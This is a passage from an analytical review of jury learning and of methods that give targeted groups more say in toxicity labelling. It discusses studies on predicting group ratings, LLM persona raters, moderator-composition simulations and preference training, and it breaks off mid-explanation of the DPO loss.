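In jury learning, whoever runs the classifier can choose the jurors alone, whereas in an American trial lawyers for both sides argue over who should sit on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group, by accident or on purpose, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. Three of the moderators said they had given groups more or less say partly based on what they expected those groups to find toxic.

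The researchers reply that ordinary classifiers already reflect some group of raters that nobody deliberately chose or can see. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try other juries on the same system. People could then object to a jury, much as American lawyers can bring a Batson challenge when the other side seems to be removing jurors because of their race or sex.

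Publishing a jury's make-up is useful but would not expose every kind of manipulation. A jury of six women and six men looks fair even if a developer tried 50 others first and kept this one because it cleared a particular set of posts. Counterfactual juries make such manipulation easier because they show which seats to change to get a desired verdict. Outsiders could detect it only by running similar experiments, so public access to the system is a stronger safeguard than a published list of seats.

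A platform could also use the jury to avoid blame by presenting an unpopular decision as the jurors' choice. Gordon and colleagues insist that the organisation remains responsible. But they leave open who should choose the jury, which comments should go to it, and how much weight its verdict should have relative to a human moderator's opinion.

Users may not accept a verdict just because a jury reached it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), American Facebook users saw moderation decisions attributed to different decision-makers. They considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of ordinary users, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had supposedly made it. Users might consider jury learning even less legitimate than those juries, because it predicts jurors' ratings without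 showing them the post.

Predicted jurors also never talk to each other. In a real jury room, one person might explain a code word and change the others' minds. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out deliberation, and they note that it also has drawbacks, such as pushing groups towards more extreme views. *Plurals* (2024) simulates deliberation with language models that play people of different backgrounds and respond to one another under rules the user sets. Such a discussion can draw only on information the models already have, so it could not replace a juror who recognises a new code word.

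Protecting raters' privacy conflicts with making juries transparent. To reserve a seat for a gay juror, a developer needs to know which raters are gay. The jury learning interface also lets users see a juror's background and past ratings, so the public version that Gordon and colleagues recommend would need to hide these details. They suggest warning raters that others might recover their private information, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn from a model about one person.

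Collecting less demographic information may not solve the problem. Jaggi and colleagues used survey answers about topics such as which online forums raters used to predict their race with 47% accuracy and their gender with 63% accuracy, which they describe as substantially better than chance. When they replaced the real traits in their model with the predicted ones, its mean absolute error rose only from 0.61 to 0.66.

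### Language models as jurors

Several researchers have since adapted the jury idea to language models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes scoring a model's response by how much each member of a chosen jury would value it, then combining those values into one score with a "welfare function". Adding up the values can let a few jurors with extreme views dominate, while following the majority can mean that the minority loses every time. A third option is to count only the unhappiest juror, which would turn any jury into a most-offended-rater rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that such a jury takes in many people's opinions but may produce an output that does not reflect their variety.

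Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, built a small version of such a system. Each juror is a set of weights on six moral concerns, including care, equality and respect for authority. The juror ranks a language model's possible responses by how well they fit these weights, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman invented jurors with sixteenth-, twentieth- and twenty-first-century values, drew juries of 30, and tested them on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four different voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jury mixed all three centuries. Reserving seats for a group also creates a mixed jury, so a developer who does this may need to choose the voting rule as carefully as the seats. The experiment is only an illustration, though, because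 Freedman set the jurors' values by hand.

A developer could also avoid collecting ratings by asking a language model to play the jurors, but this has worked poorly for predicting individuals' ratings. Xu and colleagues gave four models the demographic profiles of raters in the Kumar data and asked for the ratings such people would give. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.93, compared with 1.05 for always guessing the dataset's average rating. The other three models did worse than always guessing the average.

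Estimating a group's average opinion is easier. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 comments that at least 50 members of each relevant group had rated. They asked language models what percentage of women, for example, would find each comment toxic. One answer from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. That would make a language model a better guide than the one or two members of the group that a random panel often includes. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the errors were larger for smaller or more specific groups. Language models may therefore be least reliable for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

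*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* reports much larger errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and its averages for different age groups missed the real ones by more than 19 percentage points, even when it was told to answer as a member of the group. For people aged 50 and over, the error with this instruction was 28 points, but combining the model's ratings with a small sample of human ones reduced it to about 5. The two studies used different comments and asked different questions, so neither is enough to judge how well language models do in general. A developer using one as a juror should at least check it against some real ratings from the group.

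A jury of several different models may be less varied than it seems. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) tested 16 models from ten families on the same psychotherapy cases and found little diversity among them. Which model differed most from the rest also depended on the panel's makeup, so a model that appears to dissent may not represent a stable minority view.

Other systems choose or weight their jurors automatically. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) picks a new panel of language models for each item, as a conditional jury does, but selects those it predicts will be most reliable. If a developer measured reliability against majority labels, the system would favour jurors who agree with the majority. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) prompts one model to judge a text from several people's perspectives, then trains a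 second step to combine the results. Training thus sets how much each perspective counts, whereas Gordon and colleagues wanted developers to make that choice openly.

Even accurate imitations of people leave those people out of the decision. Munir and colleagues warn that replacing raters with language models could create a loop in which models learn from earlier models' labels and never take in new or dissenting views. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that affected people must be able to correct how a model represents them and challenge the weight it gives them. Jury learning starts from real people's ratings, but it also predicts how they would rate text without showing them the predictions. Gordon and colleagues recommend involving people in audits of the finished model, which would let some of them point out where it misrepresents them.

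## Can a classifier predict how the targeted group would rate a text?

In jury learning, a developer decides which kinds of people should judge a text. Fleisig and colleagues automated that choice with a system that predicts which groups a text targets, then predicts how members of those groups would rate it. A platform could run this system on every new post, including the many that no member of the targeted group has rated.

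### A model in two parts

One part of the system predicts how a person would rate a text, given the text and a few sentences about that person. These sentences might describe a white woman aged 55 to 64 who has a bachelor's degree, is a parent and thinks religion is very important. They can also include survey answers, such as whether toxic comments have ever targeted her. The researchers wrote these details as sentences because RoBERTa, the language model they used, might already have learned something about different groups' experiences from ordinary text. They trained it to predict each person's rating, from 0 to 4, in the Kumar data.

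The other part uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to name the targeted groups. The researchers trained it on texts whose targets people had listed. GPT-2 writes the names itself instead of choosing from a fixed list because there are too many possible targets to list. A program then converts variants to a standard name, such as "Latinx folks" to "Hispanic", and searches the rater descriptions for that name. Anyone whose description matches counts as an ingroup rater. The system predicts these raters' ratings and averages them to estimate the group's view.

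The table compares the system's mean absolute error (MAE) with that of a model that sees only the text.

| What the model predicts | Text only | With rater descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating of the members who rated the comment | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Members' ratings of comments they found at least slightly offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Variance of members' ratings | 1.69 | 1.22 |

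An average error of 0.59 is a clear improvement on 0.76, but it can still change a label. With a cutoff of 2, a comment that members would rate 2.3 on average is labelled harmless instead of toxic if the system predicts 1.7. The error was also larger for comments that members found offensive, and a priority rule needs accurate predictions for those comments to catch harm that would otherwise be missed.

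However, the test may understate how well the system estimates a group's view. Each comment had only five raters, so the "group average" often reflected the quirks of one or two people. The average of fifty members would probably be easier to predict.

### When the system asks the wrong people

GPT-2 identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of the 100 comments that Fleisig and colleagues checked by hand. With so few comments, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. A third of the groups it missed were racial, and 23% were religious.

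Suppose a comment mocks the way Black women talk, and GPT-2 identifies only "women" as the target. The search selects every woman in the pool, most of whom are not Black. The rating model correctly predicts that these women would give the comment an average rating of 1.2, so the comment is labelled "not toxic". Black women would give it 2.8, but there are too few of them in the pool to raise the average much. To a moderator, the label would look like the targeted group's judgment, with no sign that it was based mostly on predicted ratings from women who are not Black.

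The reported error of 0.59 does not include mistakes like this. Fleisig and colleagues compared the predictions with the real ratings of people in the *predicted* group, so in this case an accurate prediction of women's ratings would add no error.

The search can return the wrong raters even when GPT-2 names the target correctly, because the rater descriptions include how important religion is to each person but not which religion they follow. If GPT-2 correctly names Muslims and women as the targets of a post about the hijab, the search can find the women but not the Muslims among the raters. A newer language model would probably name targets more accurately than GPT-2, but the raters' religions would still be missing because the survey did not collect them.

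### What does the description add?

Fleisig and colleagues also trained versions of the rating model with less information about each rater. These are their errors in predicting individual ratings of all comments, whether or not the rater belonged to the targeted group:

| Information about the rater | MAE |
|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.88 |
| Race | 0.88 |
| Whether the rater thinks toxic posts are a problem | 0.87 |
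| Race, that opinion and social media use | 0.79 |
| All demographic traits | 0.79 |
| All survey answers | 0.79 |
| All demographic traits and survey answers | 0.69 |

Raters' answers to one question about toxic posts were as useful as their race, but neither did noticeably better than the text alone. Small differences in this table may not mean much. A useless fact should have left the error unchanged, but a model given only the rater's gender had an error of 1.0, well above the text-only model's.

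The largest improvement came from combining all the traits with all the survey answers. But fewer than 9% of these combinations belonged to more than one person, so a full description usually identifies one rater. Raters typically judged 20 comments each, and if the researchers split the comments at random, most raters in the test set would also appear in the training data. The model could then have learned how harshly particular people rate without learning much about any group. Adding an ID number for each rater did not help, which counts against this explanation, though the researchers suspect that their language model makes poor use of arbitrary numbers.

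Later work makes the explanation more plausible. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on five rating tasks with raters' demographic profiles as input. The models' predictions improved, but largely because the models learned how particular raters behaved, and they learned little about how demographic groups differ.

### The ecological fallacy

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues had already tried to separate the two kinds of information, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the Kumar data. Their basic model had a separate output for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added a layer for each group, such as women, shared by everyone in that group. A third version had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled people between groups at random.

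The version with real groups did not beat both of the others, as it should have if knowing someone's group helps. For women, the F1 scores were 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men, they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The researchers found no significant benefit for any of the gender, age, education or sexual orientation groups they tested.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each person in it. The sociologist William Robinson gave an example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Similarly, women might rate sexist posts more harshly than men on average, while many women rate them leniently.

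This experiment is weaker evidence against priority rules than it may seem. The model already had about 22 ratings from each person, so the experiment tested whether adding group membership improves predictions based on those ratings. The researchers also tested predictions of women's ratings on comments about all topics, not just comments about women. They expected group information to be more useful when the texts are about the groups in the model.

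Group membership might also be more useful for predicting the ratings of people who are absent from the training data. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tested models on such people, dividing a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 different ways. Demographic traits helped most when raters had mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments.

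AUC measures how well a model ranks hateful texts above harmless ones. In one favourable division, using people's real traits raised it from 64.7 to 66.0. Shuffled traits lowered it slightly, to 64.5, so the gain came from a link between people's traits and their ratings. In a less favourable division, real traits made no difference.

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses the rater's traits mainly when the prediction from the text alone is uncertain. It computes **z** = **z**ₜₑₓₜ + α**r**, where **z**ₜₑₓₜ is the prediction from the text alone, **r** is a correction based on the text and the rater's traits, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the text model's uncertainty. An obvious threat therefore gets almost the same score for every rater, while an ambiguous joke can get different scores. With BERTweet as the text model, this method raised the AUC from 71.6 to 75.7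 on a set of Reddit comments, but only from 87.1 to 87.4 on the larger hate speech dataset.

### Guessed traits and beliefs

Jaggi and colleagues concluded that developers can predict ratings effectively without asking raters for their demographic traits. They used four models to compare real traits with traits guessed from survey answers, and all four also received each rater's past ratings and survey answers.

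| Model | MAE, no traits | MAE, guessed traits | MAE, real traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Network using a small embedding model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Network using a large embedding model | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

In the first three models, guessed traits did almost as well as real ones because neither improved the predictions much. In the most accurate model, real traits reduced the error by 0.08 and guessed ones by 0.03. Some of that gap may be noise, since the same model had a lower error with past ratings alone (0.66) than with past ratings and survey answers (0.69). But the results do not show that guessed traits are always a good substitute.

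Beliefs may predict ratings better than group membership does. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Conservative raters showed the same pattern. People of the same race can hold very different beliefs, so a model given only a rater's race misses much of this variation.

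In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. These descriptions were more informative than demographic traits on every dataset where the two could be compared, except a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. On a dataset about chatbot safety, sorting raters into two groups by their values preserved 60% of the useful information in their past ratings.

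To predict how a particular person will rate a text, a developer should ask about the person's beliefs or collect some of their ratings. But a priority rule uses group membership to decide whose view should count. A white rater with strong anti-racist beliefs might give the same ratings as most Black raters, but would still not belong to the group that a racist post harms.

### Why the average can matter when individuals are hard to predict

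Suppose 60% of a targeted group and 40% of everyone else find a text offensive, and half of the raters belong to the group. Membership then explains only 4% of the variation in individual answers. Yet most of the group would flag the text and most other people would not, so the label depends on who is asked.

If the group made up 13% of the raters instead, membership would explain less than 2% of the variation, even if nobody's opinion changed. A trait can therefore look unimportant in such statistics just because few people have it.

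Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why group differences are easier to see in averages. They divide each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline for the text + deviation linked to the rater's traits + personal remainder

Averaging the ratings of *n* people from the same group leaves the first two parts unchanged. If the personal remainders are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. In the example, one member's answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. The average of 25 members' answers has a standard deviation of about 10 points, half the gap between the groups.

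Their data fit this account. In three datasets of offensiveness or safety ratings, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who rated the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Giving language models the raters' traits hardly improved predictions of individuals' ratings, but it reduced the mean squared error of estimated group averages from 0.263 to about 0.23 for models that received only instructions, and from 0.198 to about 0.18 for models with further training.

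A group's average can matter morally for similar reasons. An election can settle what a town wants even if where people live is a poor guide to how they voted. If a group deserves more say because it bears most of the harm, a developer needs to know the group's collective view. Weak predictions about individual members are no objection to using that view.

Still, an average can hide a split within the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that attacks politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it on a five-point scale, and the two groups had the same average. The men all chose the second or third point, while two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive.

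Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) found that members of the same group often disagree about how to rate a text. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, they report Krippendorff's alphas for ratings of YouTube comments about American politics. Alpha was 0.156 among women and 0.150 between women and other raters, so women agreed with one another hardly more than with everyone else. A label that follows a group's majority can therefore overrule many people whose experience was the reason for consulting the group.

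Fleisig and colleagues' model also predicts how much members of the targeted group will disagree with one another, and they suggest taking particular care with texts that divide the group. These estimates of disagreement are rough, but together with the average rating they are more useful to a moderator than the average alone.

A more serious problem is that a model can estimate group averages fairly well by predicting what people in general think, while a priority rule depends on the texts where the group disagrees with them. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could predict when a group would find a particular text more or less offensive than the group's general tendency suggested. Even the best models predicted the direction less than four percentage points better than chance.

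### Asking outsiders to estimate the group's view

A developer who cannot recruit enough members of the targeted group could ask other people what members would think. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) call this perspective taking. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, they tested it with 120 comments, half aimed at women and half at men. They first asked at least 50 women and 50 men whether they found each comment toxic. Then 258 other people estimated what percentage of women or men would call it toxic.

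When every answer cost the same, asking group members directly was more accurate at every budget. People tended to underestimate how many members would object to toxic comments and overestimate how many would object to harmless ones. Their estimates were less biased when they judged the views of their own sex.

Amin and colleagues, who reused these data, give a formula that helps explain the result. The mean squared error of the average of *k* estimates is

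μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/*k*

where μ is the bias that the estimates share, V is their variance and γ is the correlation between different people's errors. Asking more people reduces only the last term.

For example, suppose 80% of women would call a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the average of ten women's answers has an error of 0.016. Suppose also that men's estimates have a bias of 0.2, a variance of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.25 with each other. One man's estimate then has an error of 0.16 too, but the average of ten men's estimates has an error of 0.079, and adding more men can't reduce it below 0.07.

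Duan and colleagues assumed that an answer from a member of the targeted group costs ten times as much as an outsider's. When the budget paid for only one member, outsiders' estimates of the group's ratings were more accurate. For example, ten men would be a better choice than one woman for estimating how women would rate a text. With larger budgets, members' own ratings eventually became more accurate than outsiders' estimates.

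Two changes improved the estimates. Outsiders were less biased when they estimated the views of women and men side by side, perhaps because this made them think about how the groups differ. On small budgets, the best results came from combining many outsiders' estimates with one to three members' own ratings, which the researchers used to correct the bias. This method still requires ratings from some members, and the study covered only women and men, whom most people know well. Outsiders might be worse at judging the views of a small minority.

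The outgroup raters in ModelCitizens, who also had to guess the targeted group's reaction, usually overestimated harm, whereas Amin and colleagues found that people underestimated objections overall. Duan and colleagues' finding may explain the difference. If outsiders' guesses are too close to the middle of the scale, most will be too high in a dataset like ModelCitizens, where most posts are harmless. A developer could not correct this by shifting every estimate by the same amount.

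### Vicarious ratings

In another method, called vicarious rating, an outsider gives the single label they think a member of the group would choose. This is simpler than estimating a percentage, but it treats the group as if its members all agreed.

Pandita and colleagues studied vicarious ratings of 2,338 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats, Republicans and independents said whether they found each comment offensive and predicted how people with other political views would answer. Independents predicted Republicans' ratings better than Democrats did, and Democrats' ratings better than Republicans did. People in conflict with a group may therefore be poor judges of what offends it.

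Even independents were not very accurate at predicting Republicans' ratings. The alpha between their predictions and Republicans' own majority labels was 0.354. When everyone who was not a Republican gave their own opinion instead, the alpha was 0.394. The second figure comes from a larger pool of raters, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives little reason to think that trying to answer as a Republican helped. The study compared political groups, and outsiders might do better or worse at predicting the ratings of ethnic or religious minorities.

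### Asking a language model to answer as a member

Language models are even cheaper to use. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,500 Reddit comments that people had rated for offensiveness. Each model rated the comments first without a profile and then with one, such as "Black" or "woman". The researchers compared both sets of ratings with those of people in that group. They also tested profiles that combined two traits.

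The match score is based on how far a model's predicted ratings would have to move along the five-point scale to reproduce the real ones. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and each drop of 0.25 is equivalent to moving all the predictions one point further from the real ones.

Without a profile naming a rater's group, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile often made the match worse for the group it named. Among instruction-tuned models, the kind developers use for chatbots, the match score fell by 0.074 for Black raters, which is like moving about 30% of the predictions one point further from the real ratings. It fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and by 0.087 for Black women.

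Stereotypes are a likely reason. The table shows how each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the overall human average, and how much naming the group changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
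| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average, but the models rated comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. The models correctly predicted that Black raters would be harsher on average, but exaggerated the difference. A developer who used the models' ratings for a priority rule would flag comments because a model predicted that women would find them offensive, even where women do not.

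Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, usually matched a group's ratings better with a profile than without one, but they were less accurate to begin with. Larger models matched raters better overall, but a profile helped them no more than it helped smaller ones. None of the 23 models was among the strongest of 2026, so a developer would need to test current systems separately.

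Cai and Zafarani also found that profiles can make predictions worse. They gave three older language models the demographic traits of raters in two datasets, without training the models further. The AUC fell in five of the six tests, by as much as eight points.

The wording of the request may affect how well a model estimates a group's ratings. Amin and colleagues asked their models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and the models estimated women's views fairly well. A percentage can reflect disagreement among women, whereas a request to answer as a woman may lead the model to give a typical woman's answer. The studies used different models and comments, so they do not prove that the wording made the difference.

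Letting a model reason before it answers has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that models without further training estimated group averages somewhat better when they first wrote out how a text might affect someone with the given traits. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often made percentage estimates worse. Their models tended to stop estimating how many people would object and start assessing whether the comment met the definition of toxicity.

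Amin and colleagues also tested whether people or models were better at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. People did significantly better than most of the models. The models were better at estimating a group's average rating, but not at predicting the disagreements between groups that a priority rule is meant to address.

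## What happens to content and to models when a group gets more say?

If a platform gives one group more say, it will remove different comments. A chatbot trained on that group's ratings will also answer differently. Chen and Lee simulated the effect on comments, and Ali and colleagues measured it in language models. Neither study tested giving priority to the group a text targets, so both offer only indirect evidence about doing so.

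### Who wants comments removed?

Raters in the Kumar data judged how toxic each comment was and, separately, whether it should be allowed online. Chen and Lee analysed 501,540 of these pairs of answers, given by 16,221 people on 102,463 comments. They left out non-binary raters, who were too few to simulate. They counted only "should be removed" as a vote for removal. This was 15% of answers, and another 27% were "it depends on the context".

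The table shows how likely people from different groups were to want the same comments removed, with age, education and politics held constant. LGB stands for lesbian, gay and bisexual.

| Raters | Chance of wanting removal | Odds compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.33 | 1.19 times men's |
| LGB | 0.33 | 1.10 times other raters' |
| Asian | 0.39 | 1.34 times White raters' |
| Black | 0.35 | 1.59 times White raters' |
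| Hispanic | 0.33 | 1.20 times White raters' |

The chances are well above 15% because the calculation could use only comments whose raters disagreed about removal. The figures for Asian and Black raters are inconsistent, because both columns come from the same regression and the group with the higher odds should also have the higher chance. Both groups wanted more removal than White raters, but it is unclear which wanted the most.

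### Changing who moderates

In each run of the simulation, Chen and Lee drew a team of 20 moderators from the raters. They set the share of one group, such as men, and kept the team's other traits close to those of the US population. For each comment that one or more team members had rated, they picked one of those members at random and followed that person's decision. They did 2,000 runs for each mix of moderators.

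The results were measured by "toxicity reduction", the percentage by which moderation lowers the average of a group's own toxicity ratings. If women's ratings average 1.0 for all the comments and 0.8 for those left after moderation, the toxicity reduction for women is 20%.

As the share of men on the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%, the toxicity reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Mostly male teams protected men best. When few moderators were LGB, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for others, and the two reductions became equal only when about 40% of moderators were LGB.

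A team that mirrors the population would therefore still protect some groups less than others. The reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men with such a team. It was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men with a team matched to the gender, age and education of Reddit's volunteer moderators, 76% of whom are men. Under all four realistic mixes the researchers tried, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%.

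Chen and Lee also simulated panels of several moderators. Most people had rated only a few dozen comments, so the researchers used a model similar to jury learning to estimate the missing decisions. When five moderators decided by majority vote, LGB users reached parity when they made up about 70% of the pool, and Black users at about 60%.

The paper gives no parity point for Black users when one moderator decides. Using the estimated decisions, the reduction for Black users was 5.4 percentage points smaller than for White users when Black people made up 10% of the pool, and 6.0 points larger when they made up 90%. A straight line between these results puts parity at about 48%. The same calculation gives 54% for LGB users, well above the 40% found with real decisions. Part of the increase from 40% to 70% may therefore come from using estimated decisions rather than from requiring a majority.

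### A problem with scoring small groups

The protection moderators seem to give their own group may come partly from how the simulation scores small groups. Among comments with any LGB rater, 69% had exactly one, so that person's rating is the comment's entire LGB score. If the simulation also picks that person as the moderator, it compares their removal decision with their own toxicity rating, and the two will usually agree. If it picks someone else, it compares one person's decision with another person's rating, and raters in this dataset often disagree.

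LGB moderators would therefore appear to protect LGB users better even if sexual orientation didn't affect anyone's judgement. The effect is weaker for other users, whose scores average about four people's ratings.

The results for Hispanic users suggest that this problem is serious. Only 12% of comments had a Hispanic rater. If two of the 20 moderators are Hispanic, they would decide about half of the comments that have a Hispanic score. The toxicity reduction for Hispanic users was 26.6% with a representative team, but about 15%, or 11 to 12 points lower, with teams that resembled people who moderate and had fewer Hispanic members. The difference was only three or four points with estimated decisions, which come mostly from people who had not rated the comment.

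Even the estimated decisions may have the same problem. Chen and Lee adjusted them to follow each group's toxicity ratings more closely, because the real decisions did, and this could bring back some of the false effect. A better check would be to shuffle people between groups at random, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, and see how much of the apparent protection remains.

### Does the score count harmless comments that moderators remove?

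Suppose women rate ten comments 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, an average of 1.0. The toxicity reduction for women depends on which comments the moderators remove:

| Comments removed | Average rating of the rest | Toxicity reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0% |
| The 4 | 0.67 | 33% |
| The 4 and one of the 0s | 0.75 | 25% |
| All five rated 1 or higher | 0 | 100% |
| All except one of the 0s | 0 | 100% |

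Removing a harmless comment usually lowers the score slightly, because it raises the average of the comments that remain. But the score doesn't depend on how many comments remain, so a team can delete nine out of ten and still get a perfect score. A team that deleted half of all comments at random would score about zero on average, the same as one that deleted nothing.

Chen and Lee do not report how many comments each team removed, so it is unclear whether mostly female teams protected women better because they chose more accurately what to remove or because they removed more. A platform would want to know, since choosing more accurately would not necessarily mean removing more speech.

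The mix of moderators did not depend on a comment's subject, so the 40% figure does not estimate how many seats LGB people would need on a panel that judges comments about them. A priority rule could give them most of the seats on those panels without changing the panels for other comments.

### When any one of five moderators can remove a comment

Chen and Lee's supplementary results include a rule that removes a comment if any of five moderators objects. How well this rule protects minorities may still depend on their share of the pool. The table shows the difference in toxicity reduction, in percentage points, when the first group named makes up 10% and 90% of the pool.

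| Groups compared | Majority of five: 10%, 90% | Any one of five: 10%, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | −3.0, +8.1 | −11.9, +21.1 |
| LGB minus other users | −5.9, +2.9 | −13.8, +18.6 |
| Black minus White users | −5.7, +4.8 | −11.7, +20.5 |

When LGB people made up 10% of the pool, the gap between them and other users was more than twice as large under the any-moderator rule. A panel of five drawn from such a pool has no LGB member 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If one member is LGB, the other four can still remove whatever they object to. Any moderator can use the rule, so the larger group uses it more often.

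The gaps also grew because this rule removes far more comments. The original raters disagreed about whether to remove 46% of the comments in the dataset, and an any-rater rule would have removed all of these. The share would be lower on an ordinary website, because Kumar and colleagues chose contested comments. Chen and Lee report the gaps for this rule but not each group's total reduction, so LGB users may have been better protected than under majority vote and still fallen further behind everyone else.

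### Seeing toxicity and wanting removal

Women and Asian raters wanted more comments removed, but they did not rate the comments as more toxic. On the 0-to-4 toxicity scale, women's ratings of the same comments were 0.03 lower than men's, and Asian raters' were 0.02 lower than White raters'. By contrast, LGB raters' scores were 0.28 higher than other raters', and Black raters' were 0.30 higher than White raters'.

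Black raters were also harsher than White raters in the Reddit ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, while women and men rated almost alike.

A person can think a comment is toxic without thinking a website should delete it. In the original survey, Kumar and colleagues found that 30% of raters never asked for a comment to be removed, though about a tenth of those raters had called at least one comment "extremely toxic". Raters also disagreed about who was mainly responsible for dealing with toxic comments, with 47% saying the sender and only 27% the platform. Two people who find a sexist joke equally toxic may therefore want different things done about it.

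Chen and Lee's regressions compare people who gave the same comment the same toxicity rating. The table shows the first group's odds of wanting the comment removed, divided by the second group's odds.

| Groups compared | Both rated it 1 (slightly toxic) | Both rated it 2 (moderately toxic) | Both rated it 4 (extremely toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.12 | 1.38 | 2.09 |
| Asian and White raters | 1.44 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
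| Black and White raters | 1.82 | 1.11 | 0.41 |
| LGB and other raters | 1.15 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Among people who called a comment extremely toxic, women's odds of wanting it removed were about twice men's, while LGB raters' odds were about a quarter of other people's. Women may have a lower threshold for removal and LGB raters a higher one, or the groups may use the toxicity scale differently. If LGB raters give a 4 to comments that other people would rate 3, they will seem more tolerant of comments rated 4 even if everyone wants the same comments removed.

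A priority rule can give different results depending on whether raters are asked how toxic a comment is or whether it should be removed. If a platform removes comments that LGB raters score as highly toxic, it may remove many that they would have kept. If it relies on women's toxicity scores, it will miss their stronger demand for removal. Chen and Lee's measure has the same weakness. When a comment that LGB raters found toxic stays up, the measure counts this against LGB users' protection, even if those raters wanted to keep the comment.

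The difference between the two questions also helps explain why this study seems to conflict with research in which outgroup raters flagged more. Most disagreements in ModelCitizens were cases of amplified harm, but its raters were judging toxicity, not whether a website should remove the post. Goyal and colleagues' control raters, who were harsher in slightly more than half of the disputes, also rated toxicity.

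How much removal a group wants also depends on which comments it rates. Chen and Lee averaged over comments on every topic, so LGB raters could want more removal overall and still be more relaxed than other people about a joke that uses a reclaimed slur. Their results don't show whether ingroup or outgroup raters want more removal when a comment targets the ingroup.

### Training language models on one group's ratings

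Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to questions about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness (how well the model recognised and considered the user's feelings), producing 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The researchers used a model without safety training and sometimes told it to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy, so that raters would see some objectionable responses.

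They then trained seven small models, all versions with safety restrictions removed, on ratings from one group at a time. Their main method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to a prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(*s*(preferred) − *s*(rejected))

where *s* measures how much more likely the model has become to write a response since training began, on a log scale, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. At the start both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response's score becomes 2 points higher than the other's, the loss falls to 0.13.

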